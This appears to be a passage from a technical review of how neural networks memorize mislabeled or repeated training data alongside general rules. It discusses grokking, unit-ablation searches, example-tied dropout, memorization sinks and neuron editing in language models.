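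The rule was already in the weights before filtering. The filter turns any unit into a pure wave, but waves add numbers correctly only if the phase of the output weights equals the sum of the two input phases. The filter doesn't adjust phases, and the phases in the trained networks approximately met this condition. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU after training with a squaring function or a mirror-image ReLU. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong answers fell, so the memorized answers depended more on the exact shape of the activation function than the rule did.

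Selecting whole units helped much less than filtering. Liu and Lu ranked units by periodicity, or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the best subset. Even after filtering, this subset did worse than the filtered full network. They conclude that the rule is spread over many units that also help to store exceptions. Removing units therefore won't always separate the two solutions. This doesn't contradict Doshi and colleagues, who used a different activation function and less noise.

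The filter works only if we know in advance that the rule consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable description of how to recognize a horse in a picture.

### Correct sums that the output replaces

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) followed the correct answer through the layers of small language models. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so partly correct addition couldn't produce it. The model first learned to add and gave the correct answer even for the mislabeled sums. It memorized the wrong answers only later.

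The researchers then applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model still did the addition, then replaced the result with the memorized one.

An eight-layer model trained on questions about invented people used the calculation even for memorized answers. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. It could give a memorized wrong answer without identifying Drew, by linking the answer directly to the question. Yet when the researchers removed the linearly readable information about Drew from the activations, the model also got worse at giving memorized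 answers, though less so than at answering new questions correctly. Du and colleagues conclude that memorization builds on the reasoning mechanism rather than bypassing it.

In the addition model, the researchers traced part of the replacement to individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108 instead of 7564, and for this sum the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. Its response to other sums became noisier but kept the same broad pattern. Restoring the earlier activations of higher-layer neurons sharply reduced memorization and had little effect on new sums.

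With 5% noise, a model has few exceptions to store and benefits from keeping the general mechanism. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse eventually as the noise increases.

### Grokking: the solution changes while training accuracy does not

A network can also move from a memorized solution to a general one during training. This happens in grokking, or delayed generalization. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalize. Grokking is useful for testing internal signatures because the same network has perfect accuracy on the same training data before and after the change.

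Researchers can use the wave solution to track the shift from memorizing to generalizing. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed two measures for a transformer that had learned modular addition. Both start with a Fourier transform of the output scores over all pairs of inputs. The restricted loss is calculated after keeping only the few dominant frequencies, and the excluded loss after removing them. A low restricted loss means that the waves alone are enough to answer correctly. A low excluded loss on the training pairs means that the network can still answer them without the waves, presumably from memory. If the restricted loss falls while test accuracy is still poor, the network is already developing the general rule alongside its memorized answers.

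Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, calculated the corresponding accuracies for one run and found that they changed at about the time test accuracy rose. For their main measurement, which doesn't require choosing frequencies, they look for loops among the vectors the network uses to represent the input numbers, since numbers that wrap around should lie on something like a circle.

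The method, persistent homology, connects all points within a chosen distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. For 12 points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighboring points connect at a distance of 0.52 and form a loop. At 1.73, connections across the circle fill the loop in. The difference, 1.21, is the loop's persistence. Accidental loops in a random cloud of points usually fill in soon after they appear.

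In transformers that added numbers modulo 197, the largest persistence stayed at about 0.08 during the memorizing phase and rose to 0.20–0.25 as the networks generalized. The intrinsic dimension of the hidden activations fell from 20–25 to about 5. Most importantly, these changes coincided with generalization rather than with a fixed number of training steps. Networks trained on 30% of all pairs generalized after 15,000 to 20,000 steps, while those trained on 20% took 35,000 to 45,000 steps and formed loops later too. When the researchers shuffled enough labels to prevent grokking, the signature disappeared. These controls address the problem that memorizing and generalizing networks often differ in training time.

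The pattern was much less clear on MNIST. A dominant loop is a sign that a network has learned modular addition, because modular addition is circular. There is no reason to expect one in a network that has learned to recognize digits.

### Two geometric channels in image classifiers

In *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) make a broader claim for image classifiers with noisy labels. Their framework, Topo², counts loops in the network's activations on test images and divides them into two channels. They report that loops connecting different classes rise steadily with the number of memorized wrong labels, while loops within a class depend on the stage of training.

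Their own data only partly support this. In a VGG network trained on SVHN, the count of loops between classes was 125 before training, when the network had memorized nothing. It fell to 26, rose to 181 at epoch 175, and then dropped to 81 by epoch 300, although the network had by then memorized about 99% of the wrong labels. If the count rose steadily with memorization, it should not have fallen by more than half after epoch 175.

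The count within classes is even harder to interpret. Pure Gaussian noise gave an average of about 30, as did trained and untrained networks, and the researchers acknowledge that this value comes from their procedure. When they changed only how often they evaluated a network during training, which altered the random order of the training images, the count varied between 16 and 26 while accuracy changed by about one percentage point. They take this as evidence that the count contains information that accuracy lacks, but with so few runs, the variation could also be noise.

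Their training experiments are more convincing and don't depend on counting loops. They took a network that had memorized 99.9% of its wrong labels and continued training it on only the correctly labeled images. The share of memorized labels fell to 11%, and test accuracy recovered almost to the level of a network that had never been trained on the wrong labels.

### When theory allows both

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out when a simple learner can both generalize from a rule and memorize exceptions to it. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors with *d* coordinates. A hidden linear rule labels most of them +1 or −1, while a fraction *ε*, the "facts", get random labels. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts, so training is the same as with ordinary label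 noise, but the researchers score the learner both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels.

A linear classifier can't do well on both. If it finds the rule exactly, its predictions have no connection with the random labels, so it gets half of them wrong. Kernel regression is more flexible. It predicts by comparing the input with every training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, K(\rho_\nu), \qquad K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

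Here *ρ_ν* is the similarity between *x* and training example *ν*, and the learner adjusts the weights *w_ν*. In this theory, every kernel in a broad class behaves like the simple one shown, with suitable values of *μ*₁ and *μ*⋆.

In 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of about 0.01, so the linear term is about 0.01 and the squared term about 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, both are 1 (leaving aside the *μ* factors). The linear term can combine weak evidence from thousands of examples, which is how the learner finds the rule. The squared term has almost no effect unless the same example appears again, so it can store an exception without disturbing other predictions.

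The best balance depends on the share of facts. With a squared-error loss, the learner recalls every fact and also generalizes as well as this method can if

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

The ratio is 0.94 for 10% facts and 5.3 for 50%. If the squared term is weaker than this, the best generalization requires a penalty on large weights, which makes the learner forget some facts. If it is stronger, the learner recalls everything but applies the rule less accurately.

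At the best balance, storing the facts doesn't make kernel regression any worse at learning the rule, but kernel regression learns this rule slowly anyway. With a hundred times as much data, its error falls about tenfold, whereas the best possible method's error falls about a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match that rate and still recall the facts.

They also tested trained networks. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of automobiles. After training, they froze the hidden layers and refitted the output layer with different penalties. With random, untrained hidden layers, the output layer that classified new cats and dogs best gave many of the automobiles the wrong label. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the best output layer labeled every automobile as it had been trained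 to. This task is easier than the theoretical one, because automobiles don't look like cats or dogs, so the network never has to make an exception for a picture that the rule covers.

### Why one score can mislead

In many of these cases, one network has both memorizing and generalizing parts, and a single score for the whole network can't tell them apart. In the modular-addition network of Doshi and colleagues, for example, removing the non-periodic units lowers training accuracy from nearly 100% to about 65%. The network loses only its wrong answers and still applies the rule to unseen pairs, but the drop looks like serious damage on a curve of training accuracy. Random ablation removes units of both kinds, so the area under the curve mixes the two effects.

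Test accuracy, by contrast, can miss a general rule that a network has learned. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu's ReLU networks did poorly on unseen pairs, although their weights contained a nearly perfect rule. Measuring accuracy separately on correctly labeled, mislabeled and unseen examples after each intervention avoids the confusion in the ablation curve. Finding a rule that doesn't show in the output is harder, because it requires a probe or a filter suited to the task.

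## Can the memorization of one example be traced to a few neurons?

Silencing a few units is usually enough to erase one memorized label, but this doesn't prove that those units store it. Maini and colleagues searched an image classifier for the units that mattered most to each of 2,000 training images. On average, they had to silence 5.1 units to change the prediction for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. They concluded that a few neurons scattered over the layers are responsible for each memorized example. But predictions of wrong labels may be easier to change, wherever the network stores those labels. Researchers have had clearer success with training methods that force memorized information into neurons chosen in advance.

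### Searching for the critical units

The search used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. It takes one training image at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the loss on the chosen image and subtract the average loss on a random batch of training images.
2. Calculate the gradient of this difference for every unit and pick the unit with the highest value.
3. Set that unit's activation to zero.
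4. If the network still predicts the training label, go back to the first step with the damaged network.

The score of unit *j* for image *i* is therefore

$$s_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\left(\ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(x_k, y_k)\right),$$

where *ℓ* is the loss on one image and *θ_j* stands for the unit's weights. The subtraction keeps the search away from units that every image needs. Suppose one channel has a gradient of 0.9 for the chosen image and 0.7 for the average image, and another has 0.8 and 0.1. The scores are 0.2 and 0.7, so the search silences the second channel, even though the first matters slightly more to the chosen image.

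The search is greedy. It picks the unit that looks best at each step, without revising earlier choices. A smaller set might also flip the prediction, so each count is an upper limit on the number of units needed.

Adversarial examples are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still make a network predict another class. A search guided by gradients could flip the prediction in the same way, through a tiny accidental shift. To prevent this, Maini and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five noisy versions, so that a flip had to hold across slight variations of the image, not just for one exact set of pixels. They also averaged each image's count over 30 training runs.

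For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, silencing fewer than 10 units was enough to flip the prediction. The critical units were spread over several layers, in similar proportions for clean and mislabeled images. After the flip, accuracy on the remaining training images was on average 10% higher when the flipped image was mislabeled than when it was clean. That difference is hard to interpret, because the search had removed about three times as many units for a clean image. A fairer comparison would measure accuracy after removing the same number of units in both cases.

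The count also detects mislabeled data with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabeled image has a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Two measures of training dynamics reached 0.87 (how late the network learns an example) and 0.93 (how soon it forgets the example when training continues without it).

### Do these units store the label?

Removing a set of units can change a prediction even if those units don't store it. Suppose a network scores "ship" 4 points above "horse" for a horse mislabeled "ship", and scores "horse" 12.5 points above the nearest rival for a correctly labeled horse. If silencing a well-chosen unit reduces either lead by 0.8 points, the first prediction flips after 5 removals and the second after 16. These numbers are close to the real averages, but they don't require the wrong label to be stored in a special place. The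 mislabeled image has a smaller lead because it still looks like a horse, which gives it a strong rival class that a correctly labeled horse lacks.

The network also has too few channels for each mislabeled image to have its own set. The training set contained 5,000 such images, and giving each one five separate channels would take 25,000, but a ResNet-9 has only a few thousand. Many images must therefore share their critical channels, and only the combination of channels could be specific to one image.

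Maini and colleagues do not report two controls that would help settle the matter. One would count how many randomly chosen units it takes to flip the prediction for each kind of image. The other would compare clean and mislabeled images whose predicted class leads the runner-up by the same margin.

There is good evidence that mislabeled images lie closer to a decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores, than correctly labeled ones. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) calculated the smallest change in pixel values that would move a training image to the boundary. They used 10,000 images for each of many networks, counting only images whose training label the network had fitted. Some were fully connected networks trained on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, and others were small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Within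 the same network, the average distance was clearly smaller for mislabeled images than for clean ones.

They attribute this to the nearest image with a different label. If that image is 3 units away and the network fits both labels, the boundary must pass between them, so the distance to the boundary can't be more than 3. A mislabeled horse is surrounded by correctly labeled horses. On MNIST, the mislabeled and clean images closest to the boundary tended to be close to each other. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

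An image can also end up close to the boundary without conflicting neighbors. For other networks, Theunissen and colleagues replaced some training images with random pixels and kept the labels. A network can fit such an image only by memorizing it. These images ended up closer to the boundary than clean ones, even though on MNIST they were very far from any other image. The researchers speculate that little in training pushes the boundary further away from an image with no neighbors. Small distances may therefore accompany memorization in general.

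Timing may also contribute, because networks usually fit wrong labels late. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), training moves the boundary toward misclassified images until it passes them, so images that the network has only just learned to classify lie close to the boundary.

The count's success as a detector doesn't require localized storage either. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that separates clean from mislabeled examples by the number of steps in an adversarial attack. The attack changes the input and leaves every unit intact.

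This evidence makes the interpretation of Maini and colleagues much less secure, though it doesn't prove that small margins explain the counts, because distance in pixels is not the same as tolerance to losing channels. Their experiment shows that wrong labels are easier to erase than correct ones, which would be true whether five units or five hundred supported the wrong labels.

### Other searches for memorizing units

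*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for critical units behind unusual images with correct labels. It used the Waterbirds dataset, in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The exceptions form two minority groups. In a 50-layer residual network, the researchers silenced the one to three channels with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for the minority groups but by no more than about 2 for the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which fits the idea that the channels help specifically with memorized images.

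The boundary objection applies here too. Before any channel was removed, the network classified only 48% and 70% of the minority training images correctly, compared with over 97% for the majority groups, and it was probably close to misclassifying many of the minority images it got right. You et al. also selected channels by the size of their weights, which gives the same channels for every group. Removing these channels again harmed the minority groups more, as we would expect if minority images were more sensitive to damage of any kind. A fine-tuning method that targeted critical channels raised test accuracy in the worst group by about 17 points, but it also gave more weight to difficult images, which could account for some or all of the gain.

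*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* looks for units that respond to single images by applying the class selectivity index to images instead of classes. For each unit, the index compares the average activation on altered copies of the training image that activates it most with the average activation on all other images. A unit that averages 3.0 for its top image and 0.2 for the rest scores 0.875. High-scoring units appeared in every layer, but in a network trained with labels, most units in the later layers responded more specifically to whole classes than to single images. Units specific to single images were much more common in networks that learn without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image.

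This study did include a random control. In a network trained without labels, the researchers removed 10% of all units and then trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when they removed the highest-scoring units, to 56.8% with random units, and to 62.6% with the lowest-scoring ones. The high-scoring units therefore help with classification in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing them made the network forget the particular images they responded to.

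Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, argue that a network is unlikely to store random wrong labels in a few places, because the mislabeled images have nothing in common. They cite Potion, an unlearning method that weakens the weights most important to a set of unwanted examples. Potion works well when the examples share a poison trigger, a small pattern that an attacker adds to images to make the network predict a chosen class, but with random wrong labels it badly damages the rest of the network. This is evidence against the network storing all wrong labels in one shared place, but each label could still have its own small set of units, and a thousand such sets would together cover much of the network.

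The evidence from language models is mixed. Du and colleagues silenced attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word or digit to another. They reasoned that if the model looked up its memorized answers in a table, losing an important head should destroy them. In one experiment, silencing any important head harmed reasoning much more than memorized answers, which suggests that the memorized answers rely on signals from many places. In another, two heads mattered mainly for reasoning and two others mainly for memorized answers, so the two tasks relied partly on different heads.

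### Fragile examples and fragile networks

The counts for single images might help explain the fragility that Morcos and colleagues found in networks trained on random labels. If a few units can flip each training example, the whole network should fail early as units are silenced. This link is an inference, because Morcos and colleagues silenced random units and compared different networks, whereas Maini and colleagues silenced chosen units and compared images within one network.

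Random damage would also rarely silence all five units in a particular set. If we silence 10% of all units at random, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one is about 41%, but losing one is usually not enough, since the search had to continue past the first unit. Early failure under random ablation is therefore more likely to come from many small losses that add up to erase a small lead than from the loss of a few storage units.

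Small margins could explain both results. Arpit and colleagues found many more held-out images close to a decision boundary in a convolutional network trained on noise than in one trained on real data. The number of training images close to a boundary rose and then fell, because training continued to push images away from the boundary after the network had learned to classify them. The unit counts and the ablation curves may therefore both depend on how long training continues. However, Theunissen and colleagues still found the difference between clean and mislabeled images on MNIST after 1,000 epochs, so longer training doesn't necessarily remove it.

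### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where memorization would happen. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the channels of each layer into generalization neurons, which are active for every image, and memorization neurons. Each training image has a small, fixed set of memorization neurons, chosen at random, which are active only when that image is in the batch. After training, the experimenter switches off all the memorization neurons.

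In a layer with ten channels, for example, channels 1 to 4 might be active for every image. The horse labeled "ship" also uses channels 5 and 9, and another image uses 6 and 9. Every other horse in the training set pushes the shared channels toward "horse", but few images interfere with the combination of 5 and 9. The network can therefore fit the wrong label most easily in those two channels.

The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-9 trained with 10% wrong labels. For mislabeled images, accuracy is the share for which the network predicts the incorrect label it was trained on.

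| Dataset | Memorization neurons | Clean training images | Mislabeled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | off | 90.8 | 3.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | on | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | off | 99.2 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | on | 99.9 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| SVHN | off | 95.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 |

Very little memorization of the wrong labels remains. A network that had never seen them would still predict some of them by mistake. If it were wrong on 17.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, the test error rate, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, it would predict the planted label for about 1.9% of the images, compared with the observed 3.1%. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, close to the observed 0.1% and 1.4%.

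Removing the memorization neurons also lowered accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 training images by 9 points. Most of the images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset, so the method detects natural cases of memorization as well as planted ones.

A smaller network alone would not have had this effect. Networks that used ordinary dropout or had most of their weights removed still fitted over 99% of the wrong labels, with a comparable share of active units. The size of the shared group involves a trade-off. When Maini and colleagues increased it from 10% to 60% of the channels, with 10% assigned to each image's memorization neurons, accuracy after removing the memorization neurons rose from 84.2% to 93.0% on clean training images and from 2.9% to 4.9% on mislabeled ones.

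These results show that a network can keep its exceptions in separate neurons and still classify new images. They don't show that ordinary training does this, because the separation comes from the fixed assignment of neurons, and a standard network has nothing similar.

Schoepf and colleagues repeated example-tied dropout with 1,000 corrupted images and found two limits. Average test accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 89.9% after ordinary training. The method also failed on poison triggers. It separates what is specific to one image from what many images share, and because many images share a trigger, the generalization neurons learn it.

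Their own method, REM, moves corrupted labels into new channels after ordinary training. It adds these channels to the network, erases the known corrupted labels from the old channels, and retrains with all known corrupted images sharing one path through the new ones. Unidentified corrupted images can also end up on this path. REM then discards the new channels. The resulting network gave the true label for 81% of the corrupted images, averaged over three kinds of corruption, compared with 57% for example-tied dropout alone and 35% for an untreated network.

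### Memorization sinks in language models

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted example-tied dropout to language models, which can memorize passages that appear many times in their training text. They first tested whether they could find the neurons responsible for memorization after ordinary training. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. In some runs, they attached random strings of tokens (words or word fragments) to the repeated stories. Two localization methods did less damage to the model when removing the random strings than when removing the natural stories. Random strings resemble wrong labels because nothing else in the data supports them, so evidence from mislabeled images may make memorization look more separable than it is for ordinary text.

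Ghosal and colleagues found that one possible remedy, letting repeated passages update only the memorization neurons and all other text update only the rest, slowed learning because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memorization neurons also did more harm as training went on, because the two groups adapt to each other. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 5, and the memorization neurons contribute 2. The general neurons learn to supply the other 3, so the output is wrong once the memorization neurons are removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that gradient routing, a related method that directs chosen knowledge into removable weights, needs a lot of compute. At the end of training, its loss was about what a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of training.

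Memorization sinks avoid both problems by letting every passage update the shared neurons. In the small model, 70% of the neurons in each fully connected layer were shared and the rest formed a pool of sinks. Each passage had an identification number that determined which 30% of the pool was active. Training on other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons store about a passage, but it interferes less with that passage's sinks. Once the sinks have fitted the passage, its loss is low, so further training on it does little to make the shared neurons memorize it. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any one sink, because each sink is usually off.

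The separation was only partial. After the researchers removed the sinks, the loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorized and unseen stories, and the models performed about as well on unseen stories as models trained in the ordinary way. The method also requires a way to identify repetitions of the same passage. It still worked when 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but much less well at 50%.

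Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own set of sink neurons in a model with a billion weights. Each fully connected layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which 100 are active for any one article. To test whether the model could forget an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar article instead of its own. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the target article but kept facts that other articles also contained, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods, which adjust the weights after training, damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the target.

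Even in this setup, no single neuron is active for only one article. With 100 of 8,000 sinks active at a time, each sink is active for about 75,000 articles, and two articles share 1.25 sinks per layer on average. The combination of sinks identifies the article, and the researchers know the combination only because they assigned it before training.

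## Do text and image generators keep memorized items in particular neurons?

Silencing a few neurons can stop a text or image generator from reproducing a memorized item, but those neurons usually affect many items and seem to trigger recall rather than store the content. The effect is clearest in the image generator Stable Diffusion, where silencing a median of four neurons prevented an exact copy. In language models, silencing the neurons found by a search often fails to stop recall, and edits that do stop it tend to disturb other text.

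Generators have no class labels, so researchers define memorization by copying. A language model has memorized a training passage if it continues the passage word for word from its opening. A common test gives the model the first 32 or 50 tokens and takes its most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). An image generator has memorized a training picture if it reproduces the picture from its caption.

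### Two tests of localization methods

A localization method scores neurons by how much they seem to contribute to a memorized passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made the first systematic test of these methods, using two benchmarks. In one, they trained a new piece of information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method found those weights. In the other, they took passages that a model had memorized in ordinary training, silenced the highest-scoring neurons, and measured how much of each passage the model forgot. This second measure is indirect because nobody knows where ordinary training stored the passages. They tested two GPT-2 models and Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

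One of the methods, Hard Concrete, comes from network pruning and trains a mask over the neurons, with a penalty that keeps the mask sparse. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises in small steps from zero to its real value. Ghosal and colleagues used both in their experiment with repeated children's stories. As in the deletion benchmark, they ranked the neurons within each layer and silenced the same share of every layer. This tests how well a method ranks neurons within a layer, but it can't show that one layer matters more than another.

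According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the pruning-based methods did well, but removing the neurons they found often affected other memorized passages too. Those neurons therefore mattered to the target passage but were not specific to it.

The benchmark with planted information shows only that a method can find a localized memory if one exists. It can't show whether natural memories are localized, because the experimenters themselves confined the planted information to a few weights. The deletion benchmark uses real memories, but a method can succeed at it by finding neurons that the model needs to recall text in general.

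### Rare words and an early attention head

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model with 12 layers, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024). They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the second half. The model reproduced all 50 remaining tokens for 442 paragraphs. For 12,422 others, it matched at most 10 tokens before its first mistake.

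They first looked for the cues that triggered the copying by replacing one token of the opening at a time. Replacing a single distinctive word could greatly shorten the copied text. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. On average, though, memorized paragraphs were harder to disrupt than other continuations.

Memorized paragraphs also had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. To test whether the weights with large gradients mattered, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget a memorized paragraph *x* while leaving its predictions for other paragraphs *z* unchanged. The training minimized

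$$-L(x;\theta) + D_{KL}(z;\theta,\theta_0),$$

where *L* is the loss on the second half of the memorized paragraph and the other term measures how far the predictions for *z* have moved from those of the original weights *θ*₀. Ten training steps on the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients erased more of the memorized text, and did less damage to other text, than ten steps on all the weights. Changing a random 0.1% did not work.

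The chosen weights clearly matter, but 0.1% of this model is on the order of 100,000 weights. That is a loose bound on where a paragraph is stored, since fifty tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carry at most about 780 bits. Other text also changed somewhat, and replacing a memorized continuation with a chosen paraphrase was harder than erasing it.

An attention head in layer 1 stood out in several of the analyses. It attends mainly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", which are often the words that disrupt the copying most when replaced. This suggests that the head helps the model recognize which paragraph it is in, but doesn't show that the head stores the paragraph.

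Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* against tying memorization to specific weights. They continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints and inserted chosen passages into the data. The models needed a fair amount of repetition to memorize a passage, and later checkpoints memorized more readily, even when the text was unlike the rest of the training data. States spread across the model triggered the recall, and the model used its general language ability to produce the text. Unlearning methods made the models worse, and stricter tests showed that they often failed to remove the memorized information.

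A few weights may help the model recognize a rare phrase, after which much of the network helps produce the next 50 tokens. This would reconcile these results, because damaging those few weights would stop that phrase from triggering recall but leave most of the stored information in place.

### How memorization forms during training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked memorization through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model they chose 32 memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, 32 that appeared five times or fewer, and 64 comparison passages it had not memorized. They left out code and repetitive text, because a model can continue an obvious pattern without having stored the text.

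They split each weight update into parts with different sources, such as the passage itself, other training text and weight decay. If *u* is one of these parts, the change it makes to the loss on passage *x* is

$$I(x) = -\|\Phi(x)\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi(x),u).$$

*Φ*(*x*) is the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged along the path of the update *u*, which training subtracts from the weights. The update therefore lowers the loss and helps the model learn the passage if the cosine between *Φ*(*x*) and *u* is positive, and makes the model forget it if the cosine is negative. Eichin and colleagues calculated these terms from simulated updates at saved checkpoints because the original optimizer states were unavailable.

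In the model with one billion weights, loss on the frequently repeated passages separated from loss on the comparison group after about 256 steps, and loss on the rarer passages did so after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. Updates from a memorized passage also pointed more directly toward learning that passage, with cosines of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated passages, about 0.25 for rarer ones and about 0.18 for the comparison group.

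Training on other text kept counteracting the memorization of the repeated passages but was close to neutral for the rare passages that were also memorized. Eichin and colleagues conclude that some passages need many repetitions because the model keeps partly forgetting them, mostly in its lower layers. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found repetition necessary while some models memorize passages that appear only a few times in training.

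Eichin and colleagues then ranked individual weights by how much they had helped the model learn the 64 memorized passages, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the billion-weight model, zeroing 0.002% of the weights (fewer than 20,000) stopped it from reproducing any of the passages exactly. Its average loss on the comparison passages rose by less than 0.1.

This test excluded the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Training on the memorized passages had changed these vectors a lot, but zeroing parts of them damaged ordinary predictions as fast as memorized ones. Large updates are therefore a poor guide to where a model stores a passage.

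Most of the weights they zeroed were in attention layers, so they also tried removing whole heads. After they removed the first head of the first layer, the model could reproduce only 5 of the 32 repeated passages and 1 of the 32 rare ones. Removing a single head also worked in models with up to one billion weights, but no single head had this effect in models with 1.4 billion or more.

A head whose removal affects nearly every memorized passage is part of a shared mechanism, not a store for one item. The loss on comparison passages also rose by about 0.25, multiplying perplexity by 1.28, so the damage extended beyond memorized text.

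Exact matching makes such damage look more selective than it is. If a damaged model still has a 95% chance of getting each token right, and mistakes are independent, it reproduces a 32-token passage only 19% of the time (0.95³²). Most passages then count as erased although the model still predicts nearly every token correctly. Comparing the share of correct tokens in memorized and ordinary text would be fairer than comparing exact copies with average loss.

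### Editing a neuron's output

A neuron in a transformer's fully connected layer has an activation *aᵢ*, which depends on the text, and a fixed output vector *vᵢ*. The layer adds up their products:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Silencing a neuron removes its whole contribution, including anything it does for other text. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the neuron's output vector so that the neuron pushes the model away from one word of the memorized passage (*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*).

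For a given word, the search selects up to five layers that favor it and up to five neurons in each, or at most 25 of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, the main test model. It keeps only neurons whose output vectors strongly raise or lower the word's score. The method then tries to reverse each neuron's effect on the word, at 20 times the original strength.

The edit achieves only part of the requested change, because the scores of about 50,000 tokens all depend on the same 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to the word's score, and the edit is meant to change this to −20, a difference of 21 points. If the edit achieves 20% of that change, the neuron's contribution becomes 1 − 0.20 × 21 = −3.2. If it achieves only 4%, the contribution is still positive, at 0.16. When the researchers edited only one position, all 28 passages where the edit achieved less than 5% of the requested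 change remained recoverable.

The stronger version of the method chooses several words in the passage where an edit should work well. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages, generating 21 continuations of each opening by greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and random sampling. They counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched the passage's next 20 tokens. To measure side effects, they took other sentences where the model had correctly predicted one of the edited words and counted how often it no longer did after the edit.

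| Change to OLMo-7B | Average changes per passage | Passages still recoverable | Same words lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at one position | 2.8 | 63.6% | 7.1% |
| Edit at several positions, up to 5 changes | 5.0 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Edit at several positions, up to 20 changes | 19.4 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| Silence the neurons chosen for the 5 changes | 5.0 | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| Edit random neurons instead | 5.0 | 100% | 0.1% |
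| REVS, an earlier editing method | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

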